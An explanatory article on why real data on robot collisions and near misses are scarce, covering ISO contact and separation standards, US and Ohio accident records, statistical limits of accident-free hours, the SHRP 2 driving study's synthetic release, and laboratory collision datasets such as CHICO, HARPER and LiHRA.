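# Scarce Safety Data in Human–Robot Interaction and the Use of Synthetic Hazards

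## Contacts, near misses and what a safety assessment must know

Human–robot interaction (HRI) is any situation in which a person and a robot share a space or a task. In factories the robot is often a collaborative robot, or cobot, an arm designed to work near people without a fence. Before a company uses a cobot, someone has to produce a safety assessment, a documented judgement that the risks of that particular use are acceptably low. This judgement requires evidence about impacts, trapped hands and near misses. Such events are rare, and companies seldom record them with sensors good enough to learn much from. Researchers have therefore started to stage them in laboratories or generate them with simulators and AI models.

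Take a cobot that lifts a box from a bench and holds it out to a worker. Twice the worker takes the box and puts it aside. On the third round somebody calls, the worker looks away, and the arm keeps coming. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, a dataset for research on risk monitoring, staged much the same sequence: two ordinary handovers, then one in which the robot hits the person. (They told the actor to behave as if the hit were a complete accident.)

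The contact between the worker's hand and the gripper in the first two rounds is intended contact, meaning touch that is part of the task. The blow in the third round is a collision, meaning unintended contact between the robot and a person or an object. If the worker had stepped back in time, so that the box passed a few centimetres from the shoulder, it would have been a near miss, meaning an event that came close to a collision without contact.

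No agreed distance defines a near miss between a person and a robot. ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's technical specification for collaborative robots, defines seven terms, but "near miss" is not among them (ISO, 2016). Researchers have to set a threshold for each dataset, and a threshold based on distance alone works badly for handovers, because a good handover reduces the distance to zero.

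ISO defined two kinds of contact, which differ in whether the body part can move away. If the box knocks the worker's shoulder and the shoulder can recoil, the contact is transient. If the box pins the worker's hand against the bench, the contact is quasi-static. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compares quasi-static contact to clamping and transient contact to a bump or knock. A person can tolerate a good deal more force from a bump than from clamping. The same arm at the same speed can produce either kind of contact, depending on whether there is a bench behind the hand, so a recording that omits the bench lacks information needed to assess the injury.

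### Keeping the robot away, or keeping the blow mild

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four types of collaborative operation that ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and in hand guiding, the person steers the arm. Only the other two, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting, let a robot continue its own work while someone is nearby.

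Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a laser scanner covers an inner protective field and an outer warning field. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between operator and robot, $d_0$ the edge of the protective field and $d_1$ the edge of the warning field. Between the two edges the robot runs at this fraction of its nominal speed:

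$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

Beyond $d_1$ it runs at full nominal speed, and inside $d_0$ it stops.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to come to rest in time. ISO calls the shortest permissible gap the protective separation distance, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the sum that ISO/TS 15066 gives for it:

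$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot stands still, $S_r$ how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a person's reach, and the two $Z$ terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the first three terms with the speeds of robot and person, $v_r$ and $v_h$:

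$$(v_r + v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{\text{stop}}$$

In a made-up but plausible example, a robot moves at 1 m/s while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The required separation is then 1.1 metres before any margins, and 0.8 metres of that comes from the person's assumed walk.

Most of the distance therefore depends on a guess about how the person will move. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that the usual guess, a constant human velocity, predicts the smallest gap poorly and causes unnecessary stops. They use measured human acceleration in the prediction instead. If they are right about the unnecessary stops, a factory's log of protective stops is a poor count of near misses, because some entries will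 be stops for people who were never going to reach the robot.

A handover is awkward for separation monitoring in any case, because the task requires the gap to close. Either the arm has already stopped when the hand arrives, or the cell needs power and force limiting as well. This second safeguard accepts that contact can happen and keeps it mild. The controller restricts the robot's speed and force so that a blow or a squeeze stays under a limit for the body part concerned. (The early limits, as DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains, drew on injury data and a map of human pain thresholds.)

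Contact with a force-limited robot can still cause harm. Nelson Shea asks whether a weak, force-limited robot is still acceptable if it handles a knife. RIA (2018), the American robotics trade association, states in its report on test methods that nobody should consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box", because it is one component of an application.

### The standards since 2025

ISO wrote its 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, as a supplement to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. In 2025 it published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, as an incomplete machine. It now divides robots into Class I and Class II and sets out a test for the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the program, and now contains most of the requirements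 of ISO/TS 15066.

The calculation of the separation distance is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to comply has to follow it. The contact limits are in Annex M and the methods for validating force-limited applications are in Annex N. Both of these annexes are informative, meaning they are guidance. An integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a workplace, still can't ignore the subject, because the main text has its own clause on verifying biomechanical limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new editions, also finds a more explicit link in the new one between separation monitoring and functional safety, which is roughly whether the sensors and controls can be relied on to work.

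ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complement on its web page for the new Part 2, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* expects the specification to become a separate standard eventually.

The 2025 ISO editions no longer use the term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative. Researchers still say "cobot", but the distinction matters for safety data. A recording of an arm in an empty laboratory describes the arm, but the risk also depends on what the arm holds and who stands next to it.

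Part 2 of the standard applies to industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The ISO figures are therefore at best a rough guide for a robot in a kitchen. The EU Machinery Regulation covers machinery more generally. It requires manufacturers to adapt their protection against dangerous contact both to people who only share a space with a machine and to people who interact with it.

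### Severity, probability and the sensors

ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (ISO, 2010). A draft revision was open for public comment until September (ISO, 2026). *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) divides the probability of harm into three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and what chance people have of avoiding the harm.

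Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker takes 400 boxes a shift from the cobot, looks away at the wrong moment once in 200 handovers, and fails to get clear in one of every 50 such moments. That makes two dangerous moments a shift and one collision every 25 shifts. If the worker looked away once in 2,000 handovers, the same robot would be involved in one collision every 250 shifts. Finding out which rate is correct requires observing ordinary work, probably for a long time.

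Assessing severity requires data on the force and pressure of the contact, the body part involved, whether that part was free to move, and what the gripper was holding. A laboratory can measure many of these with instruments, without an accident. Data on severity and likelihood therefore come from different sources, and good data on one can't replace data on the other.

The choice of sensor also matters. Cameras and lidar, which maps a scene with laser light, capture the approach. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) compared a safe and a dangerous handover by a UR10 cobot, scoring each moment from 0 to 1 on several hazard indicators. The arm made the same movement in both, so the speed indicator did not distinguish them, peaking at about 0.55 each time. The distance indicator also reached its maximum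 in both, but it stayed there much longer in the dangerous handover.

Their third indicator concerns the worker's attention. It depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction of the head and the direction of the robot:

$$r = 1 - e^{-(\theta/c)^2}$$

The constant $c$ sets how steeply the score rises. The score is zero when the worker faces the robot and reaches its maximum at about ninety degrees. Katranis and colleagues gave this indicator twice the weight of each of the others. They chose this weight themselves, and comparing two scenarios can't validate it. An experienced worker, for example, may look away quite safely. Still, it seems right that a monitor that follows only the robot's motion will miss the difference between this handover and this accident.

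Images show that two things touched, but not how hard. To estimate the force, Plahl and colleagues used the torques at the robot's joints. They subtracted the torques that the arm's own motion should produce from the measured ones, which leaves the effect of outside forces on the arm. The method works when a body blocks the camera's view, and it can detect a knock that falls between two lidar frames a tenth of a second apart. It cannot detect a near miss, because nothing pushes on the arm without contact. A worker who tugs a box out of the gripper also produces an outside force, and the torques alone do not show whether the contact was intentional. They also do not give the pressure on the skin, which depends on the area of contact.

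Microphones record information that images and torque readings lack, such as a shouted "stop" or a cry of pain from someone out of view. In a near miss, a gasp may be the only evidence that the person noticed. But sound reveals little about distance or force, and factories are loud. Researchers are therefore interested in multimodal datasets, which hold synchronised recordings from several kinds of sensor. The synchronisation is needed to tell whether a shout came before or after a blow.

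### Three uses of hazard data

Engineers want hazard data to train a detector, test a system, or estimate how often harm will occur. A recording that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another.

A detector that learns from examples needs many varied, labelled ones, including harmless cases that look alarming, like the worker who grabs the box roughly. The share of collisions does not have to match reality. Half of the training clips can show them, and probably a fair share should, since one collision in ten thousand clips would give the detector little to learn from. The formulas of Katranis and colleagues do not need a large labelled dataset, but somebody has to choose their weights by hand.

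Testing requires more realism. It checks whether the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, responds correctly and in time, so each test case needs a known right answer and must not have been used to train the detector. Timing must be accurate, because at the speeds in the example above, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay brings the person and the robot 26 centimetres closer together. But a test case need not be common, because one failure, even in a bizarre situation, proves that the safeguard can fail.

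Estimating how often harm will occur requires the base rate, the frequency of an event in real operation. Measuring it takes a denominator, such as hours worked or handovers completed, and recordings that nobody has filtered for interesting moments. Staged events, the collisions and near misses that people act out or provoke for a recording, can't provide a base rate. Three of the six scenarios in *LiHRA* contain a collision because the researchers scripted them that way. The new EU regulation won't necessarily provide the missing data. It requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to allow the recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year, but only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks.

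Synthetic data come from a simulator or a generative model instead of a recording of the world. Recordings of staged collisions are not synthetic, because the contact is real even if the person expects it. A physics simulator computes motion and contact from explicit models of bodies and forces. It can estimate the force of a collision, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions about mass and stiffness. A generative model is an AI model that learns patterns from existing images, video or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Its video of a collision can look convincing without containing any measurement of force.

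Plahl and colleagues were sceptical about simulation for risk assessment. They wrote that existing tools often lack realism, because the models are simplified and sensors are hard to include, and that simulating an entire process is impractical because human behaviour is too complex. I think this objection applies more strongly to simulated accident rates than to simulated test cases.

A single simulated handover can expose a flaw in a safeguard even if the simulated worker is crude. But an accident rate calculated from a thousand simulated handovers depends on how often the worker looks away, which is chosen by whoever sets up the simulation. Someone therefore has to observe real workers first and count how often they look away.

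## Accident records and the missing near misses

Official accident records are a poor source for counts of real events. The agencies that keep them collect reports of deaths and injuries, often with only a few sentences about each. They have little reason to hear about near misses, such as a worker stepping back in time to avoid being hit by a robot.

### Deaths, amputations and cut hands

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a census of deaths at work, which it compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the census for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the narrative describes direct contact with a robot moving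 under its own power.

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Where the narrative describes the task, it is usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne judged that most of the robots were traditional industrial ones. The typical victim seems to have been someone fixing a large machine, so these deaths are of little use for judging the risks of passing boxes back and forth with a cobot.

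Even the count of 41 is uncertain. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. The counts presumably differ because they used different definitions of a robot. There is no settled definition, and the census had no separate code for robots, so Layne relied on keywords and expected to have missed some cases. Keyword searches can also include irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list of investigated accidents with the keyword "robot", includes nine deaths between January 2019 and February 2024, one of them from natural causes.

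OSHA, the federal safety regulator, also publishes reports of severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

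*Time series, seasonality and trend evaluation* gives a total of 70,241 severe injury reports in that database for 2015 to 2021, so roughly one in a thousand involves a robot. OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports* has 1,190 forklift injuries in two years. These figures don't show that robots are safer than forklifts, because nobody has counted the hours that people spend near either.

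Insurance claims also capture minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Many claims did not involve a robot hitting anyone. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth for slips and falls. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time of the injury.

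Suresh and colleagues class three quarters of the claims as collaborative, but this is not a count of cobot accidents. Their category covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding in a shared workspace, and the data begin years before cobots were common. Claims fell by about half over the period, and they suggest that better safety standards may have helped. They may be right, but they could not calculate claim rates because they had no reliable employee counts, and the series ends in 2020, when the pandemic shut many plants for weeks.

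Other countries have similar records. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 reported accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

These studies contain little about newer kinds of robot. The Ohio study came out in March 2026, but its newest claim is from 2020. It lists 158 claims from the service sector, but 98 of them came from temporary workers sent to manufacturing sites, rather than from workplaces such as hospitals or hotels. The Ohio scheme would presumably count a humanoid robot that fell on somebody as "mobile", the same category as driverless carts. Meanwhile, exposure is growing. According to NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, US sales of professional service robots rose by 48% in 2022, to 158,000.

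### A report of two sentences

On February 29, 2024, a worker in Caney, Kansas, was adjusting a six-axis robot arm in a packaging area when the arm struck the worker and broke six ribs. The full narrative in RecallCheck's *Spears Caney Inc*, a copy of the OSHA severe injury report, is two sentences long. One describes the blow and the injury, and the other records that there was no lockout, meaning that nobody had cut the robot's power and secured the switch.

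The report also has codes for the injury, the body part and the type of event. It lists packaging machinery as the main source of the injury and the robot arm as a secondary source, so a researcher who sorted by main source would file this accident under packaging machinery.

Six broken ribs suggest a great deal of force, but the report doesn't give the force or the speed of the arm. It also doesn't mention what was behind the worker, so a reader can't tell whether the contact was transient (a blow) or quasi-static (a squeeze). It omits whether the worker was upright or leaning into the cell, and whether the arm was in a slow manual mode or running its normal program.

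The arm's controller probably held the joint positions at the moment of impact, and perhaps the motor currents, but the public report omits these and the model of the robot. It also leaves out how many times people had adjusted that arm without a lockout and without injury. It could have been a hundred times or none, so the risk can't be estimated from the report. Developers who turn injury reports into synthetic images or video have to make up whatever the reports lack.

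Longer narratives help somewhat. In OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* on a 1994 death, the worker was bending over a wheel inside a machine, holding the robot's controls, and "apparently activated the robot". This gives his posture and a cause, though "apparently" shows that the investigator inferred the cause. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 1984 death in more detail. The robot pinned a die-cast operator against a safety pole, stalled, and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next station, who couldn't see the accident site, heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The hissing was the first evidence of the accident, and no instrument recorded it.

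Useful detail sometimes comes from outside the official record. In an account relayed by Fortune (2023), two unnamed witnesses said that in 2021 a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer who believed it was off and pushed its claws into the engineer's back and arm. Tesla's injury report to the county listed a "laceration, cut or open wound".

The Ohio claims show how common such gaps are. Each narrative is only one to three sentences long. Two reviewers read each one, and a third settled disagreements. They could not determine whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of the claims, or whether it had power in about 33%. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed narratives, and Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number. Both changes would be easy to make, but the records would still lack force curves.

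### Why near misses leave less trace

If the arm in Kansas had missed the worker's chest by ten centimetres, the employer would not have had to notify OSHA. Employers have to report only deaths, inpatient hospitalisations, amputations and the loss of an eye, and OSHA removes reports from the dataset if the injury turns out to be less serious than these. The dataset also leaves out most employers in states that run their own safety programmes, and covers only about half of US workers.

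Insurance claims have a lower threshold, but they still require an injury or illness, and even injured workers may not file them. Suresh and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, lost work time and a poor understanding of the system as reasons. After a near miss, a worker has some of the same reasons not to report it and no medical bill to recover by doing so.

A protective stop can leave a log entry even when nobody reports anything. The entry probably records only a time, a stop code and perhaps the zone that somebody entered. This is an inference from how the safeguard works. Separation monitoring needs a scanner and a safety controller but not a camera, so there is often no reason for a log entry to have video attached.

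Logged stops also look more reassuring than they should. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker on December 2, 2024. The worker entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A coworker at the control panel, who did not know anyone was inside, then reset the machine.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence with a driverless forklift in 2015. The vehicle stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction, and it would resume by itself once the obstruction was gone unless somebody had pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe that a warehouse worker pulled a piece of plastic from under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view, and the forks came down. Until the last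 few seconds, a log of either event would have shown a safeguard working correctly. Workers may well have cleared blockages the same way before. If so, each time was a near miss that looked like routine work.

Privacy limits the sharing of whatever video exists. OSHA removes names and dates of birth from its reports before publishing them. Video of a factory floor is much harder to anonymize than text, because the face and posture that identify a worker are also what a researcher wants to see. Workers may also reasonably worry that their employer will use the footage to discipline them.

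The evidence on liability is more indirect. OSHA lists underreporting by employers among the limits of its data but gives no motive. Schoonover and colleagues invite people to contact NIOSH about deaths for voluntary, anonymous investigations, and the offer of anonymity suggests that some employers would otherwise refuse. A company that hands over a recording of a near miss also gives proof that it knew about the hazard, which presumably makes its lawyers wary of sharing one.

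Proprietary information had been removed from the death narratives that Layne searched, so Layne left brand names out of the search terms. This makes it hard to tell from these records whether one model of robot has killed people at several plants. Companies are probably even less willing to release video, which would reveal much more, such as the product, the layout of the cell and the pace of the line.

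### How many hours without an accident are enough?

A company might answer that its cobots have never hurt anyone. How much this proves depends on the number of hours behind it. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

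$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$$

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a cobot's accident rate is below one in a million hours, a company needs about three million hours of operation without an accident. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One cobot working 2,000 hours a year would take 1,500 years to reach that total. A fleet of 1,000 would take eighteen months, but a single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

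The rule requires much less data for frequent events. The invented cobot from the previous section has one collision every 25 shifts, or every 200 hours if a shift lasts eight hours. About 600 hours, or 75 shifts, without a collision would be enough to rule out a rate that high. The amount of data needed is a problem only for rare events, which include fatal accidents.

Pooling a fleet also assumes that the 1,000 cobots are alike. If some of them hold boxes and others hold knives, the pooled rate describes neither group. A new gripper or a software update may also change the rate. If it does, the hours logged before the change are weak evidence of the current rate.

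Under-recording makes matters worse. If the records catch only a fraction $p$ of the accidents, recorded accidents arrive at the rate $p\lambda$, and the bound on the true rate becomes

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{pn}$$

If the company records only one accident in ten, it needs thirty million hours. A clean record from a plant where nobody reports minor blows is therefore weak evidence even that minor blows are rare.

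Near misses should be more frequent than collisions, so collecting a usable number of them takes fewer hours of observation. But estimating a collision rate from a near-miss rate requires knowing how many near misses occur for each collision, and that takes a study that records both.

### What road researchers did instead

Road safety researchers have run such a study. In the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), more than 3,500 volunteers drove with cameras and sensors in their cars, according to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*. The equipment recorded about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of ordinary driving. That is too few hours to satisfy the rule of three for a rate of one in a million hours, but crashes are far more common than that.

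Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, ran a dozen algorithms over 5.5 million trip files to find possible crashes and near-crashes. People then checked the results and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. A near-crash in SHRP 2 is an event in which somebody had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The database also includes baseline driving for comparison, which collections of accidents lack.

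The SHRP 2 count works out at about 44 crashes per million miles. *SynSHRP2* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the US rate of police-reported crashes in 2022 as 3.29 per million miles. The ratio of about thirteen to one is rough, because the years and drivers differ and SHRP 2 includes minor crashes that nobody would report to the police. It still gives some idea of how much an official record can miss, even without counting near-crashes.

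The study cost about $155 million. Researchers need approval from an ethics board to use the original data, and their access expires. Shi and colleagues therefore made a public version with 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes. That is 3.7 near-crashes per crash, compared with 1.7 in the 2016 count. The ratio varies even within one driving study, so it can't safely be assumed to hold for cobots.

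The public version is only partly synthetic. The speeds, accelerations and brake signals come from the real cars, and trained coders wrote the descriptions. Shi and colleagues replaced the imagery. They took up to five still frames from each event, including the start, the driver's reaction and the impact, and sharpened them. A model then labelled every pixel by the kind of object it belonged to. They kept the parts of the picture that could not identify anyone. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redrew the vehicles and pedestrians in the same places, with an add-on that held it to the original outlines where an object's direction mattered. The redrawn impact frame then served as a reference for the others, so that a black car stayed black in every frame.

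Without these controls, the generator made mistakes that matter for safety. In one example it drew the car ahead facing the wrong way, which turns a rear-end conflict into a head-on one. When Shi and colleagues relied on a detailed text description, the generator added a vehicle and gave the traffic lights the wrong colours. They present side-by-side examples in which the full method avoids such errors, which is encouraging but doesn't give an error rate.

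They also tested six classifiers on motion data without pictures, using five seconds of speed and acceleration around each event. The best one assigned the right severity in 88% of cases. At identifying which of 16 kinds of conflict had occurred, such as one with a car ahead or a parked car, the best reached 59%, but mostly by getting the common kinds right. No classifier got above 21% when the results were averaged over the 16 kinds, so that rare ones counted equally. A factory's list of protective stops contains less information than those five seconds of data, so it would probably be at least as hard to interpret.

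A factory version of SHRP 2 would need a different way to find the moments worth checking. On the road, an algorithm that detected sudden deceleration produced the highest share of real crashes and near-crashes, because a driver who avoids a crash usually brakes hard and the car records it. Beside a cobot, the person is often the one who avoids the collision, and the robot's joint data then look the same as on any other cycle. Cameras or scanners would have to track the worker continuously, and reviewers would have to agree on what counts as a near miss before checking the clips.

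## Collisions on camera and lidar: CHICO, HARPER and LiHRA

Footage of real robot accidents is hard to obtain, so researchers usually record collisions in laboratories. Three of these datasets track a person's body before and during unintended contact with a robot. Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues (2022) filmed people working at a bench beside a robot arm for CHICO, the dataset introduced in *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*. For HARPER, Avogaro, Toaiari and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring 3D Human Pose Estimation and Forecasting from the Robot's Perspective*, asked people to walk alongside Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, and to walk into it. For LiHRA, Plahl and colleagues staged a handover that ends in a collision.

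| | CHICO | HARPER | LiHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 hired operators | 17 students | apparently one actor |
| Robot | KUKA arm | Spot | Franka arm |
| Recordings | 240 videos of about a minute | 607 short sequences | 6 recordings, 7 minutes in all |
| Unintended contact | 226 collisions, unscripted | 5 of 15 actions, acted | 3 collisions, acted |
| Body tracking | 15 joints, estimated from video | 21 joints, from markers on a suit | 5 points, from worn trackers |
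| Data from the robot | joint positions | joint positions, images from its own cameras | joint positions, speeds and torques |

None of the three papers mentions a microphone, and none of the datasets includes direct measurements of contact force or pressure. The CHICO arm detected contact with torque sensors in its joints, but Sampieri and colleagues released videos, skeletons and calibration data without the torques.

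### How the contacts came about

The collisions in CHICO were unscripted. Sampieri and colleagues hired 20 people with an average age of 23, gave them a short course on working with the arm, and set them seven tasks at a 90 by 60 centimetre bench, each with a time limit. In one task, the operator carried small plastic pieces from one end of the bench to the other while the arm refilled the loading bay, so the operator had to reach past the arm. In another, operators needed both hands to carry heavy tiles and had to twist away from the arm, which was the main cause of collisions in that task. Polishing a tile led to the most collisions, because operators bent so far over the work that they couldn't see the arm.

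Three cameras filmed the bench at 25 frames a second. Software estimated the positions of the operator's joints from the video, with an average error of 2.5 centimetres, so nobody had to wear a suit or markers. In the seventh task, the operator hammered on a piece of metal that the arm held still. The task produced no collisions, and Sampieri and colleagues kept it to check that a detector raises no false alarm when a hand repeatedly comes down close to the robot.

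Sampieri and colleagues picked out excerpts with collisions from sessions that ran from October 2021 to March 2022. The videos contain roughly one collision a minute, but that figure doesn't measure how often collisions happened over the full sessions.

The collisions in HARPER are more obviously staged. Avogaro and colleagues put 17 university students in motion-capture suits and had them perform 15 actions with Spot in an empty area measuring six metres by six. In four of the actions, the student walks into Spot while it stands still, turned to a different angle each time. In a fifth, Spot follows the student in a circle until they collide. Five more are deliberate touches, kicks and punches. In most of HARPER's crashes the person moves into the robot, although the usual concern with cobots is that the arm will move into a person.

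Four of the remaining actions are acted near misses. In one, the student walks towards Spot and stops just before touching it. HARPER has no distance threshold for a near miss, so the action's name serves as the label.

The motion-capture system located each marker to within a fraction of a millimetre, while Spot recorded the same scene with five cameras on its body and one on its gripper. The dataset therefore pairs a nearly exact record of each moment with the robot's partial view of it. Avogaro and colleagues synchronised the two to within two milliseconds.

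Plahl and colleagues recorded LiHRA with an automotive lidar sensor placed 13 metres from the robot. They chose it partly because lidar doesn't capture identifiable faces, which removes one obstacle to sharing factory footage. The actor wore virtual-reality trackers on the head, hands and shoulders. Besides the handover script, there is one in which the actor polishes boxes that the arm holds out and another in which the actor stands near the moving arm. Each script has a safe version and a version with a collision.

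LiHRA's 4,431 lidar frames cover about seven minutes. The three recordings with a collision make up just over three of those minutes, and most of that is ordinary movement. If each contact lasts half a second, the three collisions fill about 15 frames, or one in 300 of the total. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right in 99.7% of frames. The dataset is useful for checking whether a monitor reacts to these three collisions, but it is far too small to train a detector to recognise new ones.

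### When distance counts as contact

Cameras don't register touch, so Sampieri and colleagues and Avogaro and colleagues both define a collision by distance. They treat each of the person's limbs and each segment of the robot as a cylinder around the line between two joints. Let $d_{ij}(t)$ be the distance between limb $i$ and robot segment $j$ in frame $t$. There is contact if

$$\min_{i,j}\, d_{ij}(t) < \theta$$

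The threshold $\theta$ is 13 centimetres in CHICO, where one frame below it is enough, and 10 centimetres in HARPER.

The collision distances make more sense if they are measured between the centre lines of the cylinders, because a 13-centimetre gap between surfaces seems more like a near miss. HARPER's cylinders have a radius of 5 centimetres, so two of them touch when their centre lines are exactly 10 centimetres apart. In CHICO, the robot's cylinders have a radius of 4 centimetres, which leaves 9 of the 13 centimetres for half the thickness of an arm and a small gap.

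Sampieri and colleagues applied a distance rule of this kind to the recorded positions, and it found all the collisions they had labelled and no others. The margin must have been narrow, though, because in the task with the small plastic pieces, the operators' limbs often passed within a few centimetres of the arm, and the estimated joint positions were off by 2.5 centimetres on average.

A distance rule also treats a graze and a shove alike, and it doesn't show whether the person meant to touch the robot. Intention is given by the action's name in HARPER and by the script in LiHRA. Plahl and colleagues also score risk and estimated force on continuous scales, without a distance threshold that separates contact from no contact.

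### Predicting a collision a second ahead

A robot needs some warning to avoid a collision, so Sampieri and colleagues gave a forecasting program 0.4 seconds of a person's movement and had it predict the next second. They compared the forecast with the robot arm's path, which they knew because they had programmed it. The program predicted a collision if the forecast put one of the person's limbs within 13 centimetres of the robot arm.

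They scored the predictions by precision, the share of warnings that are right, and recall, the share of collisions that get a warning. With $TP$ for correct warnings, $FP$ for false ones and $FN$ for missed collisions, these are

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Sampieri and colleagues' own forecaster, SeS-GCN, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.54, so most of its warnings were right but it missed nearly half of the collisions. Its reported F1 score was 0.64. The formula gives 0.66 from these figures, so the reported score is presumably an average over parts of the test. The weakest forecaster they tried had an F1 score of 0.31.

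These results come from 21 collisions involving two people. If recall counts whole collisions, 0.54 is about 11 of the 21, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 74%. An older forecaster, STS-GCN, had a recall of 0.61 and an F1 score of 0.63, but the test is too small to show which forecaster is better.

So many collisions went unpredicted for at least two reasons. First, SeS-GCN's forecasts were inaccurate. One second ahead, they misplaced joints by an average of 8.5 centimetres and the right hand by 12.6, nearly the full 13-centimetre threshold, and the hand is the body part most likely to be near the robot arm. Second, Sampieri and colleagues left all collisions out of the forecaster's training data because they wanted it to model correct collaborative behaviour, without the recoil and pause that follow a blow. The forecaster therefore never trained on the movements of people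 who were about to be hit.

Forecasts have improved slowly since then. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a forecaster that also takes the robot's movement into account. Its average error on CHICO one second ahead was 7.9 centimetres, against 8.6 for SeS-GCN in the same comparison. A simpler version without the robot's movement as an input still had a lower error than SeS-GCN, at 8.1 centimetres.

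*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps SeS-GCN unchanged. It measures the forecaster's errors on recordings that were not used in training, then draws a region around each predicted joint that is large enough to allow for those errors. Errors at neighbouring joints tend to occur together, and *CRISP* uses this to keep the regions small. The regions are meant to contain the person's entire movement, at every joint and every moment of the forecast, in 90% of cases.

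The system then gives a warning if the forecast itself comes within 20 centimetres of the arm, or if at least a fifth of the region around either wrist overlaps the danger zone. This raised recall from 0.47 to 0.68 and lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.65. About one warning in three was therefore false, even in a test with many collisions. In a factory where collisions are rare, the share of false warnings would be much higher. (Sampieri and colleagues used a different threshold, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.)

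The 90% guarantee holds only if the new movement comes from the same kind of situation as the recordings used to set the size of the regions. Wei and colleagues checked it on sequences without collisions, where the regions contained the whole movement 89.9% of the time. The higher recall is encouraging, but a person about to collide with a robot may well move differently, so the guarantee doesn't obviously cover the cases that matter most.

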